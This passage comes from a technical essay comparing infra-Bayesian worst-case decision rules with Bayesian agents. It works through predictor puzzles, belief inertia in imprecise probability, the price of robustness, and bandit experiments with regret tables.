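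The repair is partial because it requires a law close to the truth. Murphy gives up less than 0.2 a round by sticking to the square-free positions and gains 1. If the nearest law constrained the environment much less, he would have no reason to play the trick, and nothing would rule out the flaw.

### When things go better than expected

Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It rains and the agent stubs its toe, as it expects in a world that Murphy runs. Then the sun comes out and it finds a coin in its pocket. No law on its list accounts for so much good luck, and a policy with low regret can do anything in situations that never arise in the worst case, so the agent could now touch the stove and its policy would still have low regret.

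Kosoy replied that an agent touches a stove because it is exploring, as the early chemists did, and that a natural learning algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring the stove, and that it's odd for the weather to undo what the agent had already learned. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound alone doesn't stop the agent from touching the stove, and gave a cleaner example of the difficulty.

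In her example, one observation is harmless and the other causes a loss of 1, while one action causes no loss and the other causes a loss of 0.1. The agent's only law allows anything. Always taking the action with no loss is optimal. Taking the other action after every harmless observation is equally optimal in the worst case, because Murphy can inflict the loss of 0.1 only by showing the harmless observation and giving up a loss of 1. If the environment shows only harmless observations, this second policy incurs an unnecessary loss of 0.1 in nearly every round.

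Kosoy suggested requiring that a policy stay optimal when a little noise enters the environment, which would pick out the sensible policy here. She then found that the requirement doesn't generalise easily, because an environment can obey two laws with no single policy that is optimal for both. She also suspects that an agent with a rich enough prior can never rule out touching the stove, since there might always be some way touching it helps. Even if she is right, the theory still lacks a formal reason to prefer the sensible policy to the silly one.

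### Evidence chosen to mislead

Aryal and colleagues ran a simple test of the second threat. Their bandit has two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. Every round, the environment resets each arm's chance of paying out, within 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2, by a rule the agent doesn't know. An adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then cut its chance of paying out to 0.3 whenever the agent pulled it. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, so its expected payout is at least 0.4 a round.

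The Bayesian agents in the comparison each put their whole prior on one corner of the allowed range, and some of them therefore chose arm 1. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose arm 2. The experiment shows that the intervals alone don't determine a Bayesian's choice, but not that a sensible Bayesian would choose badly.

Matolcsi built a case in which a Bayes-optimal agent is fooled for much of its life. One action again carries a larger penalty than the other, and some observations are more pleasant than others. The agent's actions have no effect on what it observes, but it doesn't know this. It experiments for a while and finds no connection. Then the observations spell out a message in Morse code. It says the agent's actions haven't mattered so far, but promises a long run of pleasant observations if the agent takes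 the action with the larger penalty until a certain date. The agent complies, but no reward comes. A new message apologises for the lie and makes another offer with a later date.

Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that, for each date, it gives a prior of one in a billion to the hypothesis that this message will appear and its offer is honest. Suppose also that its only other explanation is random noise, which would produce a given 100-bit message with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. After reading the message, the agent favours the honest explanation by more than 10²¹ to one. When the offer turns out to be false, the agent drops the hypothesis about that date but keeps the one about the next. It stops complying only when the promised rewards are too far off to be worth waiting for, which takes a sizeable fraction of its expected lifespan.

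Every hypothesis in the agent's class is learnable, and none involves an irreversible mistake. The problem is that the class doesn't include the hypothesis that every message is a lie.

Worst-case evaluation doesn't fix this. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold laws under which Murphy must send the message and then keep his word, while none of its other laws requires any messages. When the message appears, the agent reasons that if Murphy had been free enough to spell out Morse code, he would have produced unpleasant observations instead. It concludes that Murphy had to send the message and therefore has to honor the offer. Assuming the worst makes the agent more trusting here, because it treats anything better than the worst case as evidence that Murphy is constrained.

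A more natural prior might avoid the problem. For every hypothesis on which the messages are honest, there is a similar one on which the agent is rewarded only for doing the opposite of what they say, and a prior that favours simplicity would give the honest one little more weight. But the same prior might also solve the problem for a Bayesian agent. In this example, the choice of prior matters far more than the choice between averaging over hypotheses and assuming the worst case.

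### Predictors

Predictors pose a different kind of threat, because a learner can lack a true hypothesis even when the rules of the game are simple and known. Kosoy and Pathak imagine Alice and Bob playing such a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class *H*. A strategy that does well against everything in *H* may be outside *H*, in which case a player who adopts it makes the other's assumption false.

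Gelb's thought experiment "Dutch-booking Bayesians", in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, measures this in money. (A Dutch book is a series of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money.) A predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. Omega asks its opponent one of the questions, and the opponent can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows the answers and can foresee how its opponent would bet on each question.

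Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no bearing on the truth. He expects to be right half the time, which makes the bet worth 5 cents. But he has only a one in four chance of being right about both questions, and the rest of the time Omega asks him one that he will get wrong. His real expectation is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1.10) - \tfrac{3}{4}(1.00) = -0.475,$$

a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set instead of a single distribution for how Omega chooses. The set contains all the distributions Bob might have adopted. For each betting plan, it includes a distribution under which Omega, whenever it can, asks a question the plan gets wrong. Every plan to bet therefore has a worst case of minus 47.5 cents, or lower if she bets on only one of the questions. Refusing is worth zero, so she refuses, and worst-case evaluation does solve the problem in this case.

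A Bayesian who suspected Omega of choosing questions this way would refuse too. Gelb answers that Bob would then have to give up his causal assumption and accept the odd idea that his bet is correlated with the truth. That seems a small concession for someone who knows that Omega can predict him. The better argument for Ingrid is that she doesn't have to guess Omega's method, because her credal set covers every method. But her refusal depends on Omega's ability to foresee her bets. If she could toss a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time on either question, and the bet would be worth 5 cents.

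Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1. Beforehand, a predictor put $10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
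| Agent takes both | 11 | 1 |

Taking both boxes is worth a dollar more whatever the prediction was, but an agent that a good predictor expects to take both will find the opaque box empty. In the experiment the agent chose a probability *p* of taking one box, and the predictor read that policy. With accuracy α, it predicted one box with probability (2α − 1)*p* + (1 − α). The agent's expected reward is then

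$$11 - 10\alpha + (20\alpha - 11)\,p,$$

which rises with *p* exactly when α is above 0.55. A predictor that is right 90% of the time makes one-boxing worth $9 and two-boxing $2. With pure guesswork, at α = 0.5, the figures are $5 and $6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on both sides of the threshold.

The result is correct but shows little about worst-case evaluation. The agent's model already contained the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and the paper notes that there was nothing to learn. Nothing was left uncertain, so there was no worst case to consider. The agent takes one box because it compares whole policies using a model in which the prediction depends on the policy, and anyone who maximised the formula above would do the same. Murphy plays a substantial role only in constructions like Diffractor and Vanessa's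 "Nirvana" rule.

A version in which the agent's law allowed any accuracy from 0.5 to 1 would be more informative. Always taking one box would guarantee $5, and always taking both only $1. The best policy would be to take one box half the time, which would be worth $5.50 at every accuracy in the range.

### What "maximal" means here

An agent with one law that plans for the worst case is maximally robust relative to that law, because no other policy has a higher guaranteed value under it. The guarantee may not hold if the environment violates the law. If arm 2 of the bandit actually paid out 10% of the time, below its supposed minimum of 40%, the agent would keep pulling it and earn an average of 0.1 a round, while arm 1 paid at least 0.3.

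The agent could protect itself against this by holding a weaker law, one that allows more distributions. But this can only lower the guarantee or leave it unchanged. At the extreme, a law that allows every outcome guarantees only the worst possible reward for either arm, so it gives the agent no reason to choose between them.

Matolcsi considers a compromise in which a law specifies what the agent knows and caps the damage from everything else. For example, the stove always burns, and the rest of the world does at most some average amount of damage per round. It is hard to choose the period for this average. If it is taken over a fixed number of rounds, a world whose good and bad spells keep getting longer will eventually violate the law. If it is taken over the agent's whole lifetime, the agent may be unable to test the law in time. Matolcsi gives the example of a law under which the stove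 burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold. He concludes that an infra-Bayesian agent would probably need a very broad class of very detailed laws for the guarantee to protect it in the real world, and he doubts that theory alone can determine which laws those are.

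## Why can worst-case evaluation lose when nothing is hostile?

A broad law gives the agent a guarantee across many environments, but the agent only ever faces one of them. If that one is mild, a less cautious policy might have earned more. The price of robustness measures the difference. Write π with subscript *M* for the maximin policy and *μ* with superscript π for the distribution over histories that the true environment *μ* produces when the agent follows π. Then

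$$\text{Price}(\mu) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}[U] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi_M}}[U].$$

The first term is the most an agent that knew *μ* could expect to earn, and the second is what the cautious agent can expect. The price can't be negative, because the maximum is over all policies, including the maximin policy. It also can't exceed the gap between the first term and the agent's guarantee, provided *μ* satisfies the agent's law. Suppose the agent can bet on drawing red or black from Ellsberg's urn and chooses red. The price is 30 dollars if the urn holds 60 black balls and zero if it holds 30 or fewer.

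The bandit papers measure regret against the maximin value. This regret can be zero even when the agent gives up a large gain by preparing for the worst case. The agent that bets on red has no regret against its 30-dollar guarantee, even if the urn holds 60 black balls and betting on black would have earned more. Kosoy and Pathak liken this benchmark to one from research on prediction, where each hypothesis lists several acceptable labels for an example. The benchmark learner there knows the true hypothesis but not which acceptable label the adversary will pick.

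### A known prior

Suppose a casino fills the urn by tossing a fair coin. On heads it puts in 60 black balls, and on tails 20 black and 40 yellow. A Bayesian who knows this values the bet on black at 40 dollars and takes it. An agent whose only law is Ellsberg's takes red, worth 30 dollars. It earns 10 dollars more than the Bayesian on tails and 30 dollars less on heads, or 10 dollars less on average.

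No cautious rule could have beaten the Bayesian here. If environment *μᵢ* comes up with probability *qᵢ*, the Bayes-optimal policy, with subscript *B*, is by definition the one with the highest average reward, so

$$\sum_i q_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_i^{\pi_B}}[U] \;\geq\; \sum_i q_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_i^{\pi_M}}[U].$$

The maximin policy can equal that average but not exceed it, however many rounds there are, because a policy can include experiments and later changes in behavior.

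The inequality assumes that the Bayesian has the frequencies right. If tails came up nine times in ten, the bet on black would be worth only 24 dollars, and a Bayesian who still thought the coin was fair would earn 6 dollars less than the cautious agent. An infra-Bayesian agent that knew the frequencies could use them as weights on two point laws, and would then bet on black like the Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent loses on average when it treats something with a stable frequency as Knightian. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether it could have learned the frequency.

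### The prior behind a cautious choice

A maximin choice often looks exactly like the choice of some Bayesian. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat a one-off decision as a game in which the agent picks an act *a* and Nature picks a distribution *P* from a set *K*. Suppose there are finitely many acts and outcomes, rewards are bounded, and *K* is closed and convex. Suppose also that the agent may randomise, and that Nature cannot react to the act. A version of von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives

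$$\max_{a}\,\min_{P \in K}\, \mathbb{E}_P[U(a)] \;=\; \min_{P \in K}\,\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_P[U(a)].$$

A distribution *P*\* that attains the minimum on the right is a least favourable prior: an agent that knew the true distribution would do worst if that distribution were *P*\*. Grünwald and Dawid show that the maximin act is also Bayes-optimal for *P*\*. The loss from robustness is therefore the loss from acting on *P*\* when the truth is something else. If the agent puts weights on several laws that its policy cannot affect, the least favourable prior keeps those weights and fills in only what each law leaves open.

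The least favourable prior need not be pessimistic. If the agent can bet only on black or yellow, that prior describes an urn with 30 balls of each, the most even split. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) make this point in defence of worst-case choice in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. The worst-case solution often matches Bayesian choice under a maximum-entropy prior, which is roughly the most evenly spread distribution that fits the known constraints, and few people call such priors pessimistic.

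A Bayesian who adopts *P*\* does not automatically get the guarantee, though. In one of Grünwald and Dawid's examples, an agent must guess a bit it knows nothing about. The least favourable prior is a fair coin, against which every way of guessing is optimal. But only an agent that guesses 0 and 1 with equal probability is sure of being right half the time on average.

Worst-case evaluation can also lose when the agent has no way to randomize. Suppose it must choose between a bet on black, a bet on yellow and a sure 10 dollars, and has no coin it can trust. It takes the 10 dollars because each bet has a guaranteed value of zero. Yet the urn always holds at least 30 balls of one of these colours, so one of the bets is always worth at least 30 dollars on average. By taking the sure 10 dollars, the agent gives up at least 20 dollars in expected value compared with the better bet, and no prior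 makes that choice the best one. If the agent could use an independent coin to choose its colour, it would be guaranteed an expected value of 30 dollars.

The theorem can also fail when the environment reacts to the agent. Ingrid refused Omega's bets because Omega chose its question after foreseeing her answers. A Bayesian who thought the choice of question was independent of her bets would always expect to gain at least 5 cents by betting on the likelier answer. Ingrid's refusal is therefore not the best choice under any such prior, and it protects her from a question chosen in response to her bets, which no such prior can represent.

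### When caution is free

The maximin policy loses nothing in any environment where it is the best policy. Sometimes it is the best policy in every environment the law allows. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers a switch. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and the contestant has no idea how he chooses.

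The usual solution to the Monty Hall problem assumes that the host chooses at random when he has two doors he could open. A maximin contestant doesn't need this assumption, because always switching wins two-thirds of the time however the host chooses. Switching is also the best policy for every way he might choose, so the contestant loses nothing by planning for the worst case. Grünwald and Halpern note that the maximin answer here agrees with the usual one.

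More often, the loss depends on which set the agent adopts. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compares two sets of possible errors in a model of how actions move an agent from state to state. One set allows only errors that follow a few shared patterns. Its maximin policy was the same as the best policy for the estimated model, so it lost nothing if the estimates were right. The maximin policy for the other set lost between 0.7 and 2.2 points out of 100. The model and rewards were the same in both cases, so the choice of set accounts for the entire difference.

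A small enough set can't cost much. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a bound for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Let *ρ*\* be the best average reward under the estimated model, and let *ρ*\* with superscript *σ* be the best guarantee over a set of size *σ* around it. Then

$$\rho^{*} - \sigma H_0 \;\leq\; \rho^{*,\sigma} \;\leq\; \rho^{*},$$

where *H*₀ is a constant for the problem. If the estimated model is right, the maximin policy earns at least its guarantee, so its price is at most *σH*₀ per step. An agent for which this product is 0.02 gives up at most 0.02 a step for its protection. The bound promises very little if the set is wide.

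### A better arm that the agent never tries

Aryal and colleagues built a two-armed bandit with a wide set of possible reward probabilities, from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The maximin agent always pulls arm 2 because it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round.

Now suppose that nothing is hostile, and that arm 1 always pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. The agent always pulls arm 2, so it earns an average of 0.30 dollars less per round than it would from arm 1. The loss keeps growing, reaching an average of 300 dollars after 1,000 rounds. Because the agent never pulls arm 1, it never sees how well that arm pays. Watching someone else pull it wouldn't help either, because under the law, arm 1's probability could still drop to 0.3 in the next round, whatever its past results.

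Aryal and colleagues call this the correct behaviour under Knightian uncertainty. That is right for an agent that knows only the two ranges. But such an agent gives no weight to the possibility that the probabilities stay fixed, whereas a person facing two slot machines would usually give it some. A later section considers whether further laws can supply that weight.

The loss varies widely over the allowed range. If the probabilities were steady and every pair in the range were equally likely, arm 1 would be better in only 28% of cases. The average loss from always pulling arm 2 would be about 0.03 a round, a tenth of the maximum loss.

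A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it also starts on arm 2. Whether it ever learns about arm 1 depends on how it believes the probabilities change over time. If it believes that each round draws fresh probabilities, past pulls carry no information, so it stays on arm 2 and loses the same 0.3 a round.

If the agent thinks the probabilities are fixed, it learns from arm 2's poor results. Suppose it always pulls the arm with the higher estimate. After arm 2 pays on only eight of 20 pulls, the agent's estimate for that arm is about 0.49, below the 0.5 it expects from arm 1. It switches to arm 1, which pays about 70% of the time, and very probably stays there.

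The agent is less likely to discover that arm 1 is better if arm 2's true average reward is 0.55. Its estimate for arm 2 then settles above 0.5, and unless an early run of bad luck makes it switch, it never tries arm 1 and averages 0.15 less per round than it could. This agent is short-sighted rather than cautious. A Bayesian that planned over many thousands of rounds would try arm 1, because each trial pull lowers its expected reward by about 0.1 but could reveal an arm that yields more in all the remaining rounds. So a Bayesian with a uniform prior finds the better arm only if it assumes fixed probabilities and either plans ahead or gets low enough rewards from arm 2 to switch.

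None of this could show up in Aryal and colleagues' comparison, because their Bayesian agents are each certain of one corner of the range and so can't learn. Only the agent certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1. It can lose up to 0.5 a round, if the true values are 0.3 and 0.8, while the infra-Bayesian agent never loses more than 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in worst-case regret comes from the comparison with this one agent.

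The Bayesians at the other three corners always pull arm 2 and have the same regret as the infra-Bayesian agent. One of them is certain of 0.3 and 0.4, which is a least favourable prior for this problem. In effect, the experiment compares Bayesians who cannot learn with a cautious agent that behaves like one of them. A fairer comparison would use a Bayesian whose prior covers many steady environments and some changing ones.

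### Ignoring useful evidence

In other problems, the maximin rule ignores useful evidence that the agent has already observed. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain complaint have disease A and 40% have disease B. A doctor has the result of a new test but doesn't know how it relates to the disease. If she treats everyone for A, she is right 60% of the time. Any rule that uses the result has a lower guaranteed accuracy, because the result might point to the wrong disease. Grünwald and Halpern study decisions of this form and give conditions under which ignoring an observation is the maximin choice.

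If the test is perfect, ignoring it means 40 fewer correct treatments in every hundred. Conditioning each distribution on the result would be even worse, because the chance of disease A could then be anything from 0 to 1, whichever way the test came out. The best guarantee would then come from choosing the treatment by coin toss, which is right only half the time. Statisticians call this widening of the range of probabilities "dilation".

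Grünwald and Halpern explain the two answers as games against different bookies. The doctor who ignores the test protects herself against a bookie who must fix the relation between test and disease before seeing the result, while the doctor who conditions and tosses a coin protects herself against one who may choose it afterwards. An infra-Bayesian agent sticks to the plan it made beforehand, so it treats for A, which avoids the second loss but not the first.

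### Belief inertia

An agent that leaves everything open can learn nothing. Recall the unfamiliar slot machine that pays one dollar on either 80% or 30% of pulls, next to a familiar one that pays on 60%. A Bayesian who gave each possibility a weight of 0.5 switched to the unfamiliar machine after seeing a single win. Suppose instead that the agent's credal set contains every possible weight *x* on 80%, from 0 to 1. After a win, Bayes' rule changes each weight to

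$$x \;\mapsto\; \frac{0.8\,x}{0.8\,x + 0.3\,(1-x)}.$$

A win raises every weight strictly between 0 and 1 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Because the function is continuous, the new weights still fill the whole interval. The lower expectation of a pull therefore stays at 30 cents, even after a thousand wins. If the machine pays on 80% of pulls, the agent loses 20 cents a pull forever.

Removing the two end points doesn't help. A weight of one in a trillion is still below 0.1% after 20 straight wins, and the set contains even smaller weights. Updating with a-measures doesn't help either. If the machine pays on 30% of pulls, any plan that sometimes switches to it earns less than 60 cents a pull on average. Never switching is therefore the plan with the best guarantee, and the update keeps the agent on it.

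Philosophers call this belief inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* traces it to at least Levi's 1980 book. It didn't trouble Walley, who thought that priors expressing complete ignorance "really are rather trivial models" and that nobody should expect much from them in practice. He thought priors close to complete ignorance could still lead to reasonable conclusions.

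The slot machine example supports his claim. If the set contains only weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent switches after seeing three wins in a row, because even the lowest weight has risen to 0.68 and a pull is worth at least 64 cents. If the lowest weight is 0.001, the agent needs eight wins in a row. In each case the lowest weight is the least favourable prior, and the agent learns as fast as a Bayesian who starts with that prior. With the full set, the least favourable prior is certainty that the machine is bad.

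Learning is harder when there are more than two possibilities. Joyce, a defender of imprecise probability, considered a coin whose bias could be anything. The agent's probability for heads on the next flip covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and it still does after 1,000 flips with 500 heads. Joyce accepted this because someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no view about how flips should change her mind. For people who want to learn, he suggested admitting only priors that give some weight to every range of biases and whose initial probability of heads lies within fixed limits.

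Vallinder proved in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that this doesn't work. For any sequence of flips and any value between the limits, some prior in the set ends up at that value. For example, with limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the set includes a prior equivalent to having already seen 5,500 heads and 1,000 tails. It starts with a probability of 0.85 for heads, and after 500 heads in 1,000 real flips it still gives 0.8. Priors based on more imaginary flips move even less.

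Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails stays within a fixed range. This seems to be a mistake, because limiting the ratio restricts only the starting probability, so his own proof that learning fails still applies. Limiting the total number of imaginary flips does make learning possible. If each prior uses at most ten imaginary flips, then after 500 heads in 1,000 real flips, every member of the set gives heads a probability between 0.495 and 0.505.

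Vallinder's main complaint is that such a limit has no basis in the agent's evidence. He argues that an agent who admits every prior compatible with her evidence would start out completely open about almost every question and stay that way on many of them. To learn, she must shrink her set of priors by a largely subjective choice. She then has much less of an advantage over the ordinary Bayesian, who also has to pick a prior. An infra-Bayesian agent is in the same position when it chooses its list of laws and their weights.

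Some think the problem is less widespread. Bradley, in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs never suffers from inertia. Rinard holds that complete ignorance is not a legitimate state of belief. But Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, raises a new difficulty with inert beliefs. Two people who have the same evidence can end up believing different things because one thought of a possibility before the evidence arrived and the other only afterwards.

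Other writers blame the way the agent updates. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that conditioning every model in a set of probability models can never narrow a probability interval of 0 to 1, whereas Dempster's rule sometimes can. But *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) points out that an agent who is ignorant about everything stays ignorant under Dempster's rule too. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes putting further degrees of confidence on the probability models, so that evidence has something to change. Infra-Bayesianism does something similar when it puts weights on laws, but this helps only if some of those laws are specific enough to be worth learning.

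### What a larger set does to the loss

Enlarging the set can never raise the worst-case guarantee, but it can raise or lower the actual loss, because that loss depends on which policy the agent chooses. The loss therefore need not grow steadily as the set expands toward complete ignorance.

The interval bandit shows how worst-case evaluation can lose when nothing is hostile. The table starts from the original ranges and lowers one end of a range at a time. The true environment is one of two steady environments, and both satisfy the law in every row.

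| Lower end changed | Guarantee | Arm chosen | Price if the truth is (0.7, 0.4) | Price if the truth is (0.3, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Arm 1, from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Arm 2, from 0.4 to 0.35 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Arm 2, from 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second and third rows the agent keeps pulling arm 2, so its earnings don't change. In the last row it becomes more pessimistic about arm 2 and switches to arm 1. If arm 1 is better, the extra pessimism happens to eliminate the loss. If arm 2 is better, the agent now loses half a dollar a round where it used to lose nothing.

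Widening an arm's range of possible rewards can reduce the most the agent could lose. Suppose arm 1's reward is between 0.3 and 0.9, and arm 2's is between 0.4 and 0.5. The agent pulls arm 2 because its minimum is higher, and may get up to 0.5 less per round than arm 1 would have given. If arm 2's minimum drops to 0.25, the agent pulls arm 1 instead and can lose at most 0.2 per round. The maximums don't affect the agent's choice, but they do affect how much it can lose. For example, if arm 2's range is 0.4 to 0.5, the largest possible loss is 0.3 when arm 1's maximum is 0.7 and 0.6 when it is 1, although in both cases the agent pulls arm 2 and is guaranteed at least 0.4.

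How the agent adds a new possibility also matters. If it merges its law with one that allows anything, it has no reason to prefer either arm. If it instead keeps the two laws separate and gives the permissive one a weight of, say, 0.2, that law contributes zero to the value of both arms. The agent's guarantee drops by a fifth, to 0.32, but it still chooses arm 2.

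## How large has the loss been in tests?

The losses in the interval bandit come from arithmetic, because none of the agents that Aryal and colleagues ran there could learn. In a second bandit, they ran agents that do learn and measured the loss caused by caution.

### The trap bandit

At the start of each run, the program picks one of the two arms, with equal probability, to be the better one. The better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. The program also makes the world either safe or risky. Only the better arm in a risky world has a trap, which subtracts 1,000 from the agent's reward on a small fraction of pulls. The agent knows these rules, but not which arm is better or which kind of world it is in.

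Aryal and colleagues compared three agents. A greedy Bayesian always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward. A second Bayesian uses Thompson sampling, so each round it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current weights, and pulls the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The infra-Bayesian agent shares their prior about which arm is better, but it treats "safe" and "risky" as a union with no weights and judges each arm by the worse of the two.

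| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior weight on "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4% |
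| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |

Regret is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world from the start. Each wrong pull adds its average loss, so an agent that pulls a trapped arm has regret even if the trap does it no harm.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 99 times the greedy Bayesian's. In mostly risky worlds, it does exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior puts the risk at 1%.

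### Where the numbers come from

Several results in the table suggest that the game lasts 100 rounds and that the trap goes off on 1% of pulls.

In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls and 40.0 to all 100. The greedy Bayesian's regret of 0.4 corresponds to one pull, and Thompson sampling's 1.6 to four. An agent that always pulled the better arm would earn 70 on average over the game, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically gives up 57% of what it could have earned.

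In a risky world, the better arm is worth

$$0.7 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -9.3$$

a pull, while the other arm is still worth 0.3. Each pull of the trapped arm therefore adds 9.6 to the regret. The median of 9.6 is one such pull, and 960 is 100 of them.

The catastrophe rates provide a separate check. A Bayesian who thinks the risk is 1% keeps pulling the better arm until the trap goes off. Its chance of setting it off within 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and Aryal and colleagues observed 65%. Half of these agents should set it off by their 69th pull. The measured median of 609.6 corresponds to 63 or 64 pulls, with a confidence interval from 53 to 77.

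The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm is better about as quickly as the greedy Bayesian, but then avoids that arm. It chooses its first arm at random, with equal odds. If that arm gives a reward, the probability that it is the better arm rises to 70%. In a risky world the better arm is the one with the trap, so the agent switches to the other arm. If the first arm gives no reward, the agent stays with it.

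The greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior interprets the same evidence in the opposite way, so it stays after a win and switches after a loss. In both cases the evidence points the right way about 70% of the time. An agent that follows it from an even start makes at most one mistaken pull in about 54% of runs, which is why the median is a single pull for both.

### A Bayesian above 4% pays the same price

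Suppose a greedy Bayesian gives the risky world a weight of *r*. Compared with the worse arm, the better arm gains 0.4 a round if the world is safe and loses 9.6 if it is risky, so its expected advantage is

$$0.4\,(1-r) - 9.6\,r \;=\; 0.4 - 10\,r.$$

The advantage is positive only if *r* is below 4%. Uncertainty about which arm is better shrinks the advantage but doesn't change its sign, so the threshold stays the same.

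A greedy Bayesian that put the risk at 5% would therefore avoid the better arm too. It would nearly always end up with the same regret as the infra-Bayesian agent in mostly safe worlds, about 40, and it would have the same protection in mostly risky ones. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%, which lie on either side of the threshold. Their results show that it is dangerous to put the risk at 1% when it is 99%, but a Bayesian with almost any other estimate would have been safe without a worst-case rule. The loss comes from avoiding the better arm, whatever the agent's reason.

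The two agents do respond differently to the size of the possible loss. If the trap's penalty were 50 instead of 1,000, the better arm would be worth 0.2 in a risky world, and the other arm 0.3. A greedy Bayesian would then avoid the better arm only if it put the probability of a risky world above 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent would still avoid it, because 0.2 is less than 0.3, and would still lose 0.4 a round in a safe world, the same amount as when the penalty is 1,000.

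A Bayesian that plans ahead would also take more risk than a greedy one, because after the first catastrophe it would know that the world is risky and never pull that arm again. Suppose it already knows which arm is better. If it pulls that arm until the trap goes off or the game ends, it gains 40 over 100 rounds in a safe world and loses about 609 on average in a risky one. The gamble is worth taking if the probability of a risky world is below about 6%. Over 1,000 rounds, the gain in a safe world is 400, while the expected loss in a risky one rises only to about 960, so the threshold is about 29%. A longer game makes the gamble more attractive to this agent but doesn't change the choice of the infra-Bayesian agent, which loses another 0.4 in every extra round of a safe world.

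### Why the agent never finds out that it is safe

No plan can earn more than 0.3 a round on average in a risky world, or less than that in a safe one, so the risky world is the worst case for every plan. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore chooses the plan that does best in the risky world, and behaves exactly like a Bayesian who is certain that the trap exists.

The agent also collects very little evidence, because it rarely pulls the arm that might have the trap. But more evidence wouldn't change its choice, just as a thousand wins wouldn't get the agent with the full credal set to use the unfamiliar slot machine. Any plan to switch to the better arm after a long run of harmless pulls would earn slightly less in the risky world, so the agent rejects it, even though switching would gain 0.4 a round in every safe world.

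A Bayesian can learn about the trap from harmless pulls of the better arm, but only slowly, because a win is equally likely in both worlds and a payout of zero is only slightly more likely in the safe one. Lowering its estimated probability of a trap from 5% to 4% would take about 23 pulls on average, and lowering it from 50% to 4% would take more than 300. A greedy Bayesian above the threshold seldom pulls an arm it is trying to avoid that many times, so in a game of 100 rounds it would usually keep avoiding that arm as well.

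Aryal and colleagues chose the union when they set up the agent. If they had made "safe" and "risky" two separate, weighted laws, the agent would have been the greedy Bayesian again.

The medians slightly overstate how much regret this choice added. One in 100 of the mostly safe worlds is risky, and in those the greedy Bayesian loses about 600. These losses are too rare to affect the median or the 95th percentile, but they add about 6 to its average regret. By the same arithmetic, the greedy Bayesian's average regret is about 7 and the infra-Bayesian agent's is about 39. When the Bayesian's prior is right, the union therefore adds about 32 to the average regret per game, even after counting the disasters it prevents.

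### What robust optimisation gives up

The trap bandit is one small simulation whose payoffs make the trade-off easy to see. Engineers have used worst-case methods on larger problems for decades, but with different kinds of uncertainty sets.

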